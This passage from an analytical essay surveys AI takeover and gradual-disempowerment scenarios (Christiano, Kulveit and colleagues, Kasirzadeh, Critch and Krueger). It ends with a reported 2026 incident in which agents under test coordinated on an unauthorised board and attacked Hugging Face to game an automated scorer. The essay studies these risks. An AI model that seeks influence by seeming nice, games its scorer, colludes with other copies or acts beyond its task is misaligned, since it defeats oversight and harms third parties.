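People can correct the measures for a while. Then the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people have to use AI to make them too. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals resist large-scale attempts at reform. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper".

The unanimity condition, which assumes everyone agrees that the transformation must stop, fits this future badly. Most people in it have only a vague sense that something is wrong. Intellectuals disagree about whether things are going well, and for a time people really are getting richer. Unanimous agreement would require an understanding of their situation that the machines have taken away. With that understanding, people might remain able to shut the systems down for many years, and until they lost that ability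 the systems would not be prepotent. People could still lose their influence over the future simply because they never learned that there was anything to stop.

On the second path, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Developers train systems by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence will perform well as long as good performance brings it influence. Christiano doesn't know how common such systems would be. He warns that choosing systems that seem nice could make matters worse, because seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence.

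In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems behave usefully until the world depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. They can then gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. Christiano expects the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others in conditions they never met in training, and more of them fail. Afterwards, people face many sophisticated influence-seeking systems that they probably can't remove.

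Those systems would be prepotent together if they transformed the Earth, even if they had never cooperated and none had a DSA. Carlsmith's "correlation DSA" covers the same situation. This could happen without any visible destruction. Military leaders might find that automated forces ignore their orders, then turn to other institutions and find that those ignore them too. There may also be little warning, because, as Christiano points out, if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

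### Gradual disempowerment

The second path involves AI systems that seek influence, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system sought power and no capability appeared suddenly. Krueger, who helped define prepotence, is a co-author.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and labour has received around 60 per cent of US output for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, so one that destroyed its own community tended to disappear with it. This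 need for people is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

AI could remove the need for people one task at a time. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. Employers must pay social security contributions and minimum wages for human workers but not for machines. People stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes them easier to replace even before the machines are ready. Companies can use their growing profits to influence governments and public opinion, and so obtain rules that increase those profits further.

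Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich, but their share of influence shrinks. For example, if people go from directing 90 units of spending in an economy of 100 units to directing 180 units in an economy of 10,000, they are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 90 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

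In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land and energy, or because suppliers stop making things that only humans buy. People might come to live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

For a long time, humans could probably reverse relative disempowerment if they all agreed to. While people still own the companies, command the police and operate the power stations, they could change the law or turn off the machines. They would lose this ability once automated forces and infrastructure no longer obeyed them. The process would then be prepotent if it were also transforming the Earth on the required scale. Kulveit and colleagues write of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", but an outcome can be irreversible in practice long before it becomes prepotent.

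"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people fail to agree because each remedy depends on an institution that AI is also changing. For instance, voters might ask the state to protect wages, but a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen. It might also use AI to shape what its citizens believe, making it harder for them to organise. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

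Accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted technological progress, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios. If AI progress stalled while half of the work still required people, they would keep much of the influence that comes from being needed, and institutions would have time to adapt.

### Slow and sudden catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes catastrophes by how they develop. Its "decisive" hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually treat as ethical or social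 problems, separate from threats to human survival.

Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" to describe an abrupt event, which may have no winner, so the word means something different here than in "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA). In one of Critch's stories, two countries each build an automatic system to detect an attack and retaliate with all-out annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. This catastrophe is abrupt, but neither country had a DSA. Conversely, a country could gain a DSA slowly by outgrowing the rest of the world for decades.

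People could disconnect both of these detection systems on any day before the malfunction, but a few minutes afterwards it would be too late, even if everyone agreed to do it. Putting people in charge of the final decision might not help, because in another version of the story a false alarm misleads the human operators and everyone still dies.

It is harder to say when accumulative risk becomes prepotence. If everyone agreed, people could switch off the AI systems that spread false news or carry out surveillance, but this wouldn't restore trust or rebuild a failed government. By definition, a technology isn't prepotent if people could stop the transformation it causes, even if they couldn't undo the damage. A society might therefore be close to collapse even though none of its AI technology was prepotent.

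The trigger could also be unrelated to AI, such as a drought. It would then be unclear whether AI had brought about the collapse. Critch and Krueger acknowledge a similar problem for unsurvivable AI. If one system builds another, and the second makes the Earth uninhabitable, they leave open whether the first has "brought about" that result.

### Extinction that people could have prevented

Critch and Krueger classify extinctive AI as a kind of prepotent AI, so the people who die out cannot stop the transformation. They could still survive by steering it, but they fail to steer it well enough.

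Suppose nobody can halt the spread of automated factories, but the factories avoid any land that the world's governments jointly declare a reserve. There is enough land for everybody. The governments argue about whose citizens should get which part, and the factories cover one region after another until no people are left. An agreement at any point would have saved the people still alive, though it would not have put them back in control.

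People might also die out because of a technology they could have stopped. This would happen in the production web scenario if people kept the power to shut the web down but never agreed to use it. The technology would not be prepotent while people had that power, and no actor would have a DSA. It would become prepotent only when too few people remained to stop it, which would be far too late for a warning.

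Governments could fail to agree even when everyone's life was at stake. Suppose ten countries each gain 5 units a year from automated economies that together create a 10 per cent annual risk of extinction, and each country that withdraws reduces the risk by one percentage point. A country that values its survival at 300 units would give up 5 units by withdrawing alone and reduce its expected loss by only 3. If all ten withdrew, each would give up 5 units and reduce its expected loss by 30, so they would all benefit from an agreement even though none has a reason to withdraw first.

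Critch and Krueger describe this sort of extinction as "somehow willful", an odd description of an outcome that nobody chose. They say the category may be very important but do not focus on it, partly because they expect that humans could not survive most prepotent systems anyway. That reason doesn't apply to technologies that people could still stop.

### Would rival AI systems protect people?

One reply to all these scenarios is that competing AI systems might restrain one another and leave humans some freedom to act. A system that attacked people would make itself vulnerable to its rivals. Human support could decide which of two AI systems prevails, as in the numerical example where humanity and the weaker system together are more powerful than the stronger one. Systems that trade with one another might also have an incentive to maintain reliable property rights, which would protect human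 owners too.

This is a fairly good reply to the fear that one AI system will attack everyone else, but a much weaker one when the harm comes from competition itself. Critch argues that rivalry may even make the worst outcomes more likely, because it favours the systems that produce things fastest. Property rights may not be enough either. People could keep everything they own and still be unable to afford food if AI companies bid up the price of farmland and energy.

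Rivals can also make peace at the expense of third parties. In the fastest version of Critch's story, a company releases bargaining software that anyone can use to create automated organisations. Within 150 days, these organisations do business with almost every major company. One of them builds free houses, eventually 100,000 a day, and homeowners receive cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Early in the second year, the leaders of the nuclear powers agree to give up their nuclear weapons, some after armed drones visit them.

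Three of the organisations then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. One organisation expands faster than the other two, but the three divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. Each fortifies its own sector against the other two. Their rivalry does not help the humans, who have no sector and no longer have nuclear weapons to bargain with.

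European governments did something comparable in 1884 and 1885, when they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory and invited no African rulers. They respected one another's property reasonably well while they took Africans' land.

If the rivals did fight, people might still lose. Critch imagines a slow war in which each side builds ever more lethal robots to kill the other side's citizens, until nobody is left on either side. Christiano adds that AI systems that police other AI systems must be able to outthink the systems they police, so people would have to automate the policing, and the police systems could turn out to seek influence too.

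### When are several AI systems one actor?

Before the three organisations divide the planet, none of them has a decisive strategic advantage. If their agreement makes them a single actor, that actor probably has one, even though no factory has changed hands. Whether anybody dominates the world can therefore depend on how an analyst counts the actors.

Critch and Krueger face the same problem with people, because they do not specify when an institution is united enough to count as a single stakeholder. They also accept that it can be useful to view the same set of machines as many systems or as one.

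A group needs more than robustness to be an actor. A market carries on when one trader leaves, but it can't accept an offer or give in to a threat. Critch advises against treating such processes as agents. A group is more like an actor if it can make a decision that its members then carry out, even when some of them lose by it. By that standard, the three organisations are one actor towards humanity while their agreement lasts, and three actors towards one another. Several hundred copies of a single model with a common plan could be one actor even without a formal agreement.

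### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some evidence of how such a group can form. OpenAI had given a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposedly isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

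The agents shared an aim because they had the same problem. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

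The agents developed a division of labour within days. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget ran low. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

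The agents' organisation was flawed. Agents adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared equipment, but one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

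The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can form a working organisation without any person planning it. It is much weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would combine against people, because about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cooperation among copies should worry a company that relies on copies of the same model to monitor one another. The model's training may also have contributed, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have believed that requests on the board were legitimate instructions.

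The incident also does not show agents trying to take power. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. How well they coordinated is also somewhat uncertain, because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that the model may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

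The group was also far from unstoppable. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Nobody knows whether the group could have replaced its coordinators if it had lost only them.
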